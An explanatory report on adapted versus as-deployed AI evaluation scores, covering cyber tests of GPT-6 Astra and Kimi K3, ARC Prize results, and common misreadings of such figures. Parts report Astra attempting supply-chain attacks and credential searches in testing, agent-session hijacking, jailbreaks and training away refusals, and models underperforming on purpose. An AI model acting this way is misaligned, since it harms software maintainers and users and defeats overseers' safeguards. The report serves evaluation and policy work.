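OpenAI based its finding partly on a simulation with tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, reports that OpenAI flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra across 54,218 tasks, or about once in 1,600 tasks, and 73 times for Sol. But Astra had more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

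Most of the difference probably comes from the tasks. OpenAI sampled everyday programming work, in which a model seldom has a reason to attack anything. AISI started from earlier incidents and built situations in which an attack could help the model reach its goal. A model can misbehave less in everyday work and still be more dangerous in the rare situation where an attack would help it, especially if it has become better at completing one. The measures also differ: OpenAI counted many kinds of serious misbehavior, while AISI's 29.2% covers only completed attacks of one kind.

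OpenAI's count is therefore a better guide than AISI's rate to how often a company's programmers will encounter problems. AISI's rate is more useful for judging what may happen when the model works on a security task with its classifiers off, so neither result invalidates the other. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorized actions in realistic browsing and office settings, which also resemble ordinary use.

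### Kimi K3 and the closed models

In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model whose weights Moonshot AI planned to release within days. On The Last Ones, K3 finished the attack in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most cyber-capable US models. The institutes also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 never managed to run code of its own choice, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

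The institutes tested the models under similar but not identical conditions. They disabled the US models' external safeguards but left K3's safeguards unchanged. This probably made little difference, because CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting the attacks, though CAISI gave no refusal rate. The institutes also had less evidence on K3, because the way Moonshot hosted the model allowed them to run only some of their tests. They estimated K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, whereas for the other models they used more tasks from more areas of cybersecurity.

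Disabling the US models' safeguards is right for comparing ability but wrong for comparing what the public can get, since the public versions have safeguards on. Someone seeking help with an attack might get more from K3 than from a stronger US model that refused. The assessment has no as-deployed scores for the US models, so readers can't tell whether the models' ranking would change with safeguards on.

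The institutes did not report fine-tuning K3, and they didn't yet have its weights. Moonshot released them later under a custom license, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. CAISI updated its page on August 12 without mentioning fine-tuning. The published scores are therefore for K3 without fine-tuning, although anyone with enough computing power can now retrain it.

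It is hard to say how much retraining would add. Removing refusals would probably do little, because K3 already attempted the attacks. Training on hacking skills barely helped gpt-oss, but results from another model can't settle the question for K3. OpenAI also used capture-the-flag exercises for that training, and practice at attacking a real browser might work better.

AISI had planned to retest K3 once its weights were out, using the method described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI had used that method to test two other open-weight models, with the same token limits as closed ones, and found that they trailed the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, and AISI got around this by trying again. AISI made no special effort to bring out the models' best performance and warned that it had probably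 underestimated them slightly. If retraining raised their scores, the real gap would be shorter than 4 to 7 months.

Runs with the same token limit can also differ greatly in cost. At the prices AISI quotes, a full run on a cyber range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. Repeated attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step, but a comparison at equal cost would show whether that happens.

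In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. It found the method effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Governments would learn more about K3's released weights from a similar fine-tuning test than from another score measured with the weights frozen.

### Whether the 2025 finding still holds

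Bowen and colleagues' finding no longer holds for the institutes' published cyber tests of closed models. In July, September and December 2026, the institutes tested such models with at least some safeguards off, with the developers' cooperation. Anthropic also gives some outside testers versions without harmlessness training, according to its September card.

The change is limited. The institutes' reports describe disabled safeguards, but none identifies a closed model as a helpful-only variant or describes training a closed model on the tested skill. Bowen and colleagues defined a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing, so a model with only its classifiers off may not qualify. Developers also grant access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

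Outside biology and cyber ability, some government evaluations still test the product with its safeguards on. In 2025 CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can operate a computer, and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with another technique to take control of the agent's session about half the time. Leaving the safeguards on was the right choice because CAISI was testing them.

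The cyber reports now lack an as-deployed score. AISI could repeat Zero Energy with the public safeguards on. At the median price, 12 more runs with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000 in tokens, and probably less if the classifiers stopped the model early. The result would show what happens when a user simply asks for the attack, but not what a skilled attacker could get by finding a jailbreak. AISI reported in February 2026 that it had an automated way to find jailbreaks for even the best-defended systems. A useful second score would therefore need two parts, one for plain requests and one for requests that use the best jailbreak the testers could find.

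## ARC Prize: two published scores for one model name

ARC Prize is a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in April 2024 to run the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which test general problem-solving rather than dangerous skills. Each puzzle in the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of colored grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The test taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, uses small 2D games without instructions, so players have to work out both the goal and the rules.

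Nothing in these puzzles would trigger a refusal, so refusals can't explain a gap between two scores, as they did in OpenAI's biology tests. ARC Prize also publishes the settings and cost of its runs, which makes it easier to see what else changed.

### The two models called o3

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for the announced model, which OpenAI had trained on part of ARC-AGI-1's public training set. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports much lower scores for the released model. The scores below are for the same 100 "semi-private" puzzles, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to developers' services to test their models.

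| Model | Compute setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Low reasoning effort | 41% | $1.22 on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% | $2.52 on ARC-AGI-2 |

"Low" means different things in the two setting names. In "low compute", it refers to the six-sample run, which ARC Prize also called "high-efficiency", while for the released o3 it is a reasoning effort. The 76% for "o3-preview (low compute)" and the 41% for "o3-low" therefore come from different settings as well as different models.

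The costs are estimates too, because OpenAI had not set a price for o3 when ARC Prize ran the first tests. ARC Prize has since revised them twice, using the prices of other OpenAI models. The two preview costs in the table match the latest assumption, $80 per million tokens. But ARC Prize also lists a cost of $66,772 for a six-sample run on 400 public puzzles. That run used 111 million tokens, which works out to about $600 per million. At $80 per million it would have cost $8,880, so ARC Prize probably forgot to update the $66,772 figure.

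The assumed token price also affects the preview's place on the leaderboard, which had a limit of $10,000 per run. The six-sample run on the semi-private set cost $2,680 at $80 per million tokens, but would have cost about $20,000 at $600. Token counts are safer for comparing such runs because they don't change when prices do.

### Why training on ARC puzzles can't explain the whole gap

The 23-point gap between 75.7% and 53% does not isolate the effect of practice on ARC puzzles, because ARC Prize lists five differences between the two models. The released o3 was a different model, could process images, had less computing power available at test time, had no direct training on ARC puzzles, and was tuned for chat and other products.

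The preview model scored 12 points higher with about 170 times as many samples, a gain that came from computing power alone. Product tuning may have raised or lowered the released model's score, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the underlying models differed. The released o3, too, may have seen some of the puzzles in training, since many are on the internet.

To measure the effect of the ARC training, OpenAI would have needed to test a version of the preview without that training, using the same number of samples. ARC Prize wrote in December that it had not yet tested one. The preview has two adapted scores and no frozen baseline, and the April scores are for a different model.

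OpenAI also gave few details of the training. In December, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI had used 75% of the public training set. In April, it wrote that the preview's training had included 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could mean that OpenAI had also trained on the public evaluation puzzles. If so, the preview's 82.8% and 91.5% on those puzzles would be weak evidence of its ability. The December description is more specific and probably correct. Training on the public training set is allowed, since ARC Prize publishes it for research and development, but such training matters for a benchmark meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems.

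ARC Prize left the released o3's results at high reasoning effort off the leaderboard because the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got about 30 right, which is 82% of the puzzles it answered but only 30% of the full set. The first figure is higher than the preview's 75.7%, and the second is lower than the released model's score at low effort. ARC Prize found that the puzzles the model finished earliest tended to be easier, so the 82% overstates how well it would have done on all 100. At medium effort, ARC Prize counted seven missing answers as wrong, which gave a score of 53%. Excluding them would have raised it to 57%.

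ARC Prize labeled the preview fairly well. It mentioned the ARC training in the first sentence of its December results, and when OpenAI released o3, ARC Prize added a notice at the top of the page saying that the two versions were different. It also started calling the earlier one "o3-preview", though the December page still has "OpenAI o3" in its title. The news site The Decoder reported the lower scores under the headline *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, which could suggest that ARC Prize had measured the same model again and found a mistake, though the article's summary mentions possible changes in architecture and training data.

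Newer models have since overtaken both versions of o3. In ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's model scores 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

### GPT-6 Astra: the same weights in two harnesses

On ARC-AGI-3, the gap between Astra's two scores comes from how the scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a harness, handles the model's memory. The model sends a request for each action in a game, and a game may take hundreds of actions. OpenAI found in July 2026 that ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

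OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of changing both features for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company kept the model's private reasoning between actions and used compaction, which summarizes a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

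ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra in September with both approaches. Its Standard harness has the same minimal interface for every developer's models and lets the model choose which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter harness adds retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has results for six levels of reasoning effort, including these four, with costs to the nearest $1,000:

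| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

All of these are frozen scores, because neither harness changes Astra's weights. The two famous figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels because ARC Prize picked the best result for each harness. The gap is 36 points when both harnesses use max effort and 45 points when both use high effort.

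Small differences within a column mean little because ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run for each result. The difference between 98.6% and 99.9%, for example, could be chance. More strangely, Astra scored twice as high on the Standard harness at no reasoning effort as at low effort. The same policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but every Astra run cost more, so ARC Prize must have made an exception.

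A model's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on both the share of games it completes and how many actions it needs compared with human players. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. With either harness, Astra at max effort scored well above that estimate.

### How ARC Prize, OpenAI and the press presented the scores

ARC Prize gave both percentages, both costs and both harnesses in the first line of its summary, and has promised to report the two kinds of result separately from now on. It next claimed that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, but it named the harness for that result, the Provider Adapter, only further down the page.

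OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Its results table puts this figure beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from the Standard harness. According to a footnote, Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, which changes two settings "to better match real-world performance". The table has no Standard harness score for Astra, so readers can't use it to compare the three models. OpenAI also quoted ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, on the 96% result without naming the harness.

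Many news outlets repeated the comparison between 99.9% and 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW did too, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison. Some launch-day coverage avoided the problem. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, put the standard result first, and the blogger Willison led with 99.9% but gave the lower score and the reason for it in the same sentence.

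TNW's own headline makes the opposite mistake and overstates the harness's effect. If the harness were responsible for the 99.9%, Sol should have reached a similar score, but it got only 38.3% on the public games with the same two settings. If Sol's score on the semi-private games also tripled, it would be about 23%. A Hacker News user, intenex, quotes OpenAI as estimating around 30%. Astra is therefore far ahead of Sol with either harness, but needs the better one to get close to 100%.

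### Which Astra score is as-deployed

OpenAI argues that its models run with retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and Codex. If so, the Provider Adapter result is closer than the Standard result to an as-deployed score for most users. A developer whose simple application discards the model's reasoning may get something more like the Standard result from the same weights.

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness so that it can compare models from different companies under the same conditions. It also believes that a truly general AI should manage with a minimal interface. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize excluded custom harnesses from the official leaderboard because they can contain their builders' knowledge of a game. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

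The Provider Adapter is less open to this objection because it manages memory and contains no strategy for the games. But it still favors developers with good memory features, so ARC Prize can't use it in place of the Standard harness when ranking models. Someone deciding whether to buy Astra would learn more from the Provider Adapter score, though either score would be misleading without its label.

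Even the as-deployed configuration is changing. In the launch post, OpenAI describes an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes in Codex beyond a single context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) and search earlier ones. OpenAI plans to turn it on by default. A score from the September harness could then understate the performance Codex users get, even though nobody has retrained the model.

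### Test-time training

Astra learns the rules of a game while it plays, storing what it learns as text without changing its weights. In test-time training, a system learns by changing its weights before it answers.

For an ARC puzzle with three example pairs, the system can create three practice problems by hiding each pair's answer in turn and predicting it from the other two pairs. Rotating and mirroring the grids gives eight versions of each problem, or 24 in all, and swapping the colors gives many more. The system trains briefly on these problems, answers the real question, and restores its original weights before the next puzzle.

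*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) reported an early success. An 8-billion-parameter model, small even then, reached 53% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles. In the best case, test-time training made a model about six times as accurate as a frozen baseline. That baseline had already been through ordinary fine-tuning on similar puzzles, so the gain came from the extra training on each puzzle. Because sixfold was the largest gain found, dividing 53% by six would not give the 8-billion-parameter model's frozen score.

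Later ARC systems also adapted to individual puzzles in other ways. In the 2025 competition on the harder ARC-AGI-2, the best of 1,455 teams scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls the "refinement loop" the year's main theme. In this loop, a system repeatedly improves a program for each puzzle, which can be done without changing the model's weights.

General-purpose models have since scored far higher. Claude Opus 5 got 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026 in ARC Prize's testing, which uses no tools or agent harness. This score is only roughly comparable to the competition scores, because the teams had strict limits on computing power and faced a different set of hidden puzzles. But it shows that a system no longer needs test-time training to do well on these puzzles.

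### Systems that go on learning in use

Test-time training makes it harder to distinguish an adapted score from an as-deployed one. If a product trains itself on each customer's problems, that training is part of what the customer gets, so the adapted score is also the as-deployed score. A frozen score would then measure a version of the product that no customer uses.

Suppose a company sells a laboratory assistant that updates its weights as it works. On the first day it scores 40% on a test of fixing faulty protocols, and after 1,000 tasks in a customer's laboratory it scores 55%. If the danger threshold is 50% and the company tested only the frozen weights, it would report a safe margin for a product that crosses the threshold in ordinary use. The later score also depends on the customer's work, and might be 45% or 65% for a customer with different tasks.

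Testers would have to leave the learning on and state how much and what kind of experience the system had. They would also need to know when the weights reset. If the weights reset after every question, as in the ARC method, testers can ask the questions in any order. If the system keeps its updates, earlier questions can help it with later ones, so the order can change the score.

The updates could also weaken the system's trained refusals, as deliberate fine-tuning can. A refusal rate measured on the first day might then be as outdated as the capability score.

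## How the cases differ and which presentations are misread

ARC Prize changed only the harness between GPT-6 Astra's two scores. In most of the other published pairs, the two scores differ in several ways at once, and some developers published only one of the two. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | What the testers changed | Scores published | What they stated about the budget | Same treatment on both sides of the comparison? |
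|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 (2024) | Left out extra safety training; other post-training differed too | Two on some tests, one on others | Number of attempts | Same tests, but training differed in unstated ways |
| OpenAI, o3 (2025) | Refusals, browsing, or both | Usually one, from whichever variant OpenAI considered relevant | Number of attempts on several tests | No: the variant changed from test to test |
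| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b (2025) | Refusals, then browsing, then skill training | Up to four per biology test | An imagined attacker's budget, not the compute used | No: rival open models had no fine-tuning or browser |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Training snapshot; some were helpful-only | Usually one in public, more in an internal report | A minimum standard for fine-tuning | Varied with the snapshot |
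| Google, Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | Removed mitigations, without a clear definition | Ability and safeguards in separate parts | Sections on elicitation | No: the older model used for comparison varied |
| CAISI and AISI, Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Outside safeguards off, for the US models only | One per model | Number of attempts | Nearly: K3 kept its own safeguards |
| AISI, GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | Cyber safeguards off | One per model | Number and cost of runs | Yes |
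| ARC Prize, o3 (2024–25) | The model, its ARC training, computing power and more | Two for the preview, two later for the release | Samples, estimated cost, share of puzzles trained on | No: five differences |
| ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Harness | Two per effort level | Cost of each run | Yes in ARC Prize's report, no in OpenAI's table |

A reader can trace a difference in scores to a single cause in only two of these cases. One is ARC Prize's test of Astra. The other is gpt-oss in biology, where OpenAI made its changes one at a time and published a score after each.

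Publishing more scores didn't always make the results clearer. OpenAI gave two columns of scores for o1 but left readers unsure which checkpoint the columns described. AISI published only one score per model in December 2026 but stated plainly that the safeguards were off.

Testers often state what a test cost to run, in attempts, tokens or dollars. They seldom state what it cost to train the variant.

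These differences invite five misreadings. Below, "documented" means a named expert or publication made the mistake in print. "Inferred" means the presentation invites the mistake but there is no clear record of anyone making it.

### A refusal read as inability

Readers can mistake refusal for inability when a system card gives only an as-deployed score, without a refusal rate. The unmodified gpt-oss scored 0.0% on the questions about biological threats, which would look reassuring if OpenAI had not also published the score of the variant trained to comply.

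Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 had no second figure. Bowen and colleagues note that Google described the model as refusing more often than earlier models but gave no refusal rates.

An empty cell can mislead in the same way. OpenAI gave no political-persuasion result for post-mitigation o1 because the model refused the task, and a reader skimming for high numbers could mistake the blank for a sign of weak capability. The EvalEval Coalition, a research group with a website for comparing AI test results, warns policymakers against treating "a missing value as a low score". The misreading is inferred, since the warning doesn't show that any policymaker has made this mistake.

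### A helpful-only score read as the ceiling

Words such as "full" and "maximal" encourage readers to mistake the helpful-only score for the highest that anyone could get. Bowen and colleagues write that a pre-mitigation model should ideally reflect a model's full capabilities, but add that better prompting or a new scaffold can still improve its performance. Further training can also raise the score, as browsing and biology training did for gpt-oss on the threat questions.

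Some variants may not be fully helpful-only. Anthropic used a version it called "low-refusal" for its chemical and biological tests of Claude 3 and 3.5. Bowen and colleagues object that the company didn't define the term, so it was unclear how often that version still refused. Its scores might have been lower than a helpful-only model's.

In one documented case of this misreading, which involves frozen scores, CAISI claimed to have measured "maximal capabilities" with only outside safeguards turned off. For strictly helpful-only scores, the misreading is inferred rather than documented.

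### An adapted score read as what users get

Developers, testers and journalists usually report a score under the product's name, even when the score comes from a variant that nobody can buy. OpenAI did this with its 71% for o3 on a programming test, and ARC Prize did it with its first scores for "o3".

The mistake appears in headlines. Punto Informatico announced that GPT-6 Astra "can carry out supply-chain attacks". AISI found this in its September tests with the cyber classifiers off. That result was a frozen score, but someone who read only the headline would make the same mistake about the public product.

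Experts can also be wrong about which configuration was tested. Mowshowitz, who follows system cards closely, wrongly assumed that METR had tested the final o1, so a busier reader would probably do no better.

If a statement doesn't specify the model's configuration, readers have to assume one. In 2024 Meta wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" from Llama 3.1 405B. Bowen and colleagues found it impossible to tell whether this referred to the model with or without its mitigations, a distinction that matters a great deal for a model with downloadable weights.

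Readers who make this mistake usually overestimate what customers can get from the product, but they can also underestimate it. If the released o1 was better with tools than its pre-mitigation version, a customer with a harmless laboratory task could have got more help from the released model than these readers would infer from the pre-mitigation score.

### An adapted score set against a frozen baseline or threshold

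This is the best-documented misreading of the five. The clearest case is OpenAI's launch table for Astra, which compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from a different harness. TNW repeated the comparison and later corrected it. Both scores were frozen, but the harness helped only one side, as skill training would in an adapted score. OpenAI's comparison of a fine-tuned gpt-oss with unmodified rivals had the same flaw, though the researchers warned readers about it.

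A danger threshold can hide an unequal comparison because it appears fixed. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at 50% because last year's model scored 40% without extra training and experts judged it harmless. This year's model scores 52% after training on the tested skill, so it appears to cross the threshold. But if the same training would have raised last year's model to 50%, the new model is only 2 points better than a harmless one. The reverse error is more dangerous, because a developer who sets the threshold using adapted scores and then tests the new model without extra training could miss a real crossing.

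Unequal comparisons are probably also common outside safety testing. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the EvalEval Coalition's website, analyzed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 181 cases, more than one organization had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. The analysis used the same threshold for every test and ignored sampling error, so chance may account for some of the differences.

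Readers can seldom find the cause themselves. Reuel and colleagues found at least one basic setting missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, most often the limit on answer length or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Where developers and outsiders had both reported a result, the developers' entries contained none of these settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average. The website collects its data mostly automatically, so it may have missed settings that a developer gave elsewhere. No comparison was possible for 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, because only one party had reported results for each pair.

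### The gap between the columns read as the strength of the safeguards

Two columns side by side encourage readers to subtract one from the other. If the helpful-only variant still gets right what the released model got right, the difference is:

gap = refusal rate × variant's accuracy on the refused questions

The gap therefore depends on the model's knowledge as well as its refusals. For example, suppose two models both refuse 90% of a set of dangerous questions. If the weaker model could have answered 20% of the refused questions correctly, its gap is 18 points. If the stronger model could have answered 80% of them, its gap is 72 points. Judged by the gap, the safeguards look four times as effective on the stronger model, even though both models refused the same share of questions.

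A large gap also doesn't show that the safeguards will withstand an attack. Two products might both score 20% as deployed and 48% in a helpful-only version, yet a good jailbreak might raise the first product's deployed score to 25% and the second's to 46%. Readers couldn't see this difference in the reported scores, because the testers asked only plain questions.

For this reason Bowen and colleagues recommend further tests of how easily people can get around the safeguards through jailbreaks, fine-tuning services and, for open models, access to the weights. Such tests would have mattered for Gemini 1.5. In their survey of developers' reports, Bowen and colleagues note that Google let customers fine-tune two versions of it without restricting the training data, so a customer could easily have trained the refusals away. A low compliance rate in the ordinary product would have given readers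 little information about that risk.

This misreading is inferred, but Bowen and colleagues come close to it themselves in their test of four models.

### Four models and two danger limits

Bowen and colleagues tested four 2024 models on multiple-choice chemistry questions and 39 unsafe requests, and used the results to show why readers need both kinds of score. They asked what a developer should do if it considered accuracy above 60% unacceptable, and what would change if it accepted up to 80%. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of the paper by the researchers' organization, FAR.AI, adds a 20% limit for compliance and calls both this and the 60% limit arbitrary.

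| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Advice with a 60% limit | Advice with an 80% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Online service only, with the weights secured | Fit for release |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | About 50% | No deployment until safeguards improve | Fit for release, but improve refusals for later models |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Possibly safe even with open weights | The same |
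| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Possibly safe even with open weights | The same |

Moving the limit changes the advice for o1 and GPT-4o, although their scores stay the same. For GPT-4o, the limit determines whether the model can be on the market. A pair of scores can't settle a release decision until someone has chosen and defended a limit, and a developer that chose it after seeing the results could pick one that gave the decision it wanted.

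The example does support using two columns. With the 60% limit, accuracy alone can't separate o1 from GPT-4o, even though the two models need different treatment. With the 80% limit, someone who looked only at accuracy would pass all four models and miss GPT-4o's weak refusals.

The main weakness is that the researchers measured accuracy on models with safeguards because they had no helpful-only versions. They chose questions that the models almost never refused, which makes this a reasonable substitute, but the results are lower bounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55%, only 5 points under the stricter limit. The questions also tested only multiple-choice knowledge, and making a weapon would require more than that.

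The compliance figures are imprecise. Five requests out of 39 is 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 27%, so the true rate could be above or below the 20% limit. GPT-4o's rate more clearly exceeds the limit, since its interval is roughly 35% to 65%.

Some of the conclusions go further than the data. Bowen and colleagues suggest that two of the models might be safe with open weights, but this treats scores from models that weren't retrained as an upper limit on capability, when open weights would let anyone retrain them. They also infer from low compliance rates that Anthropic and Google had developed effective mitigations. Those rates came from direct requests, and elsewhere in the paper they explain how easily a customer could train away Gemini's refusals. They warn that the example isn't a definitive safety assessment, and it works better as a demonstration of the method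 than as a judgment on the four models.

### Whether one column can be enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to operate in a given setting. Bowen and colleagues discuss the objection that a developer needs only one convincing safety case and can then stop testing. The developer could argue that the model can't do the dangerous task even without safeguards (an inability argument), or that the model with safeguards reliably refuses. In 2024 Anthropic relied mainly on inability arguments, while Google emphasized refusals. If the objection is right, a developer that has made one of these arguments convincingly doesn't need the second column of scores.

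They reply that developers and governments also use evaluations to plan, both for more capable successors and for the possibility that safeguards fail.

The reply largely concedes that one column can justify a single release, but each column usually contains too little evidence to support its argument. To show that a model reliably refuses, a developer needs results from determined attempts to break the safeguards, which a plain as-deployed score doesn't include. To show that the model lacks a capability, the developer needs a score that nobody could realistically exceed.

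The inability argument is also becoming harder to make for the newest models. Anthropic already relies on safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons for Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI relies on cyber safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, so a helpful-only score alone can't justify either release.

### When an elicited score bounds the risk

A test score is normally a lower bound on ability. If a model solved 48% of the tasks, it can solve about that many under those conditions, unless it was lucky or had seen the answers. A developer that wants to show a model is safe needs an upper bound, which the same score provides only with further assumptions.

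An adapted score can be treated as an upper limit on what attackers could get from a model only if the testers are at least as good at improving it as the attackers are. Judging this means comparing their skill, data, computing power and time. Forty engineers with a month and the company's own training software can probably outdo a lone extremist with rented chips. They may not outdo a government laboratory, in which case the same score is only a lower limit on what the laboratory could achieve.

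A score also remains a fair upper bound only while circumstances stay much the same. Training methods and scaffolds improve after a test, so a score that was high enough in January may be too low by December. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the test and tighten access if the score rises. After publishing the weights, it can still repeat the test but can't withdraw the model, and no team of testers can try everything that other people might do with it in the following years.

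The model must also perform as well as it can. A helpful-only variant could accept every request and still answer some badly, perhaps because it had learned to do poorly on particular dangerous tasks. Training on the tested skill can remove this behavior if the model also underperforms on the training tasks and the training penalizes it for doing so. Testers who train a model to copy human solutions may also miss strategies that work better for the model than for people. Reinforcement learning may find those strategies, but only if the model happens to try them.

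Even a true upper bound on a model's score isn't an upper bound on harm, because the test is only a proxy for the dangerous activity. METR (2026) notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was still unclear whether such a model could help a novice do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't, so researchers ran a randomized trial in the summer of 2025. A test score may overstate the danger if the practical work is the hard part, or understate it if the test leaves out something the model does well.

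Critics of capability tests similarly argue that unknown prompts or scaffolds could reveal more dangerous behavior. Bowen and colleagues answer that policymakers should treat the results as lower bounds and keep a safety margin. The size of that margin should depend on how much the developer's work has already raised the score. On ProtocolQA, the test of faulty laboratory protocols, all of OpenAI's work on gpt-oss added 1.7 points and left the model about 26 points below the expert baseline. On tacit knowledge, it added 7.7 points and left a gap of 4.3 points. To close the gap, an attacker would need about 15 times OpenAI's gain on ProtocolQA but only a little more than half its gain on tacit knowledge, so only the ProtocolQA gap looks comfortable.

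### What is known about how people read such figures

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how officials interpret AI evaluation results, so there is no measure of how common the five misreadings are. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI argues in a policy brief that companies make sweeping claims from narrow tests and leave policymakers with potentially misleading assessments. The brief evaluates the claims but doesn't measure what policymakers believed after reading them.

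Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people (10, according to the paper's abstract), including engineers, evaluators and policy staff. All the policy interviewees said people in their field needed clear takeaways because they had little time to piece together technical details. The researchers built a summary view for them. When settings are missing, it shows a plain sentence stating that nobody documented how the model was prompted. Interviewees liked the view, and one called the time saved "huge". But the researchers did not test whether it helped anyone understand the results better, and a systematic usability study is still to come.

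Older research on model cards leaves the same question open. In interviews for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), one participant compared a standard card to the summary of an academic paper, and another wondered how many people would read so much information on the job. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) reports an experiment with more detailed cards, but the researchers measured how much people used the models rather than what readers understood.

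The most closely related controlled studies are about medicines and food. *Risk communication in tables versus text* (Brick, McDowell and Freeman, 2020) randomly assigned 2,305 British adults to read about the benefits and harms of a treatment either in a small table, called a fact box, or in prose with the same content. The treatment was either antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccination for older people. Participants answered 12 questions while they could still see the information.

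Readers of the table got 79.6% of the answers right, compared with 69.7% for readers of the prose. About six weeks later, without the information in front of them, they scored 29.8% and 27.7%. The two groups felt equally well informed, so those who understood less did not seem to notice. The format also made no difference to whether they would recommend the treatment to a relative.

Presenting the numbers in a table instead of prose did not clear up a confusing label. Of the 1,519 people who left comments, about 8% asked for a larger sample, often because they thought "out of 100" meant that researchers had studied only 100 people. The phrase expressed a frequency, and the underlying studies had covered more people. The complaint was about as common with the table as with the prose. "Pre-mitigation" could cause similar confusion even in a well-designed table, because developers use it for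 different things.

Earlier trials found much larger effects. Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* describes two by researchers at Dartmouth Medical School. In one, 109 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs with fact boxes, and 122 saw them with the standard list of risks and side effects. In the fact-box group, 70% correctly identified one drug as much more effective, compared with 8% in the other group. In the second trial, which used two heart drugs, 72% of the fact-box group and 9% of the other group correctly identified how much one of the drugs reduced the risk of a heart attack.

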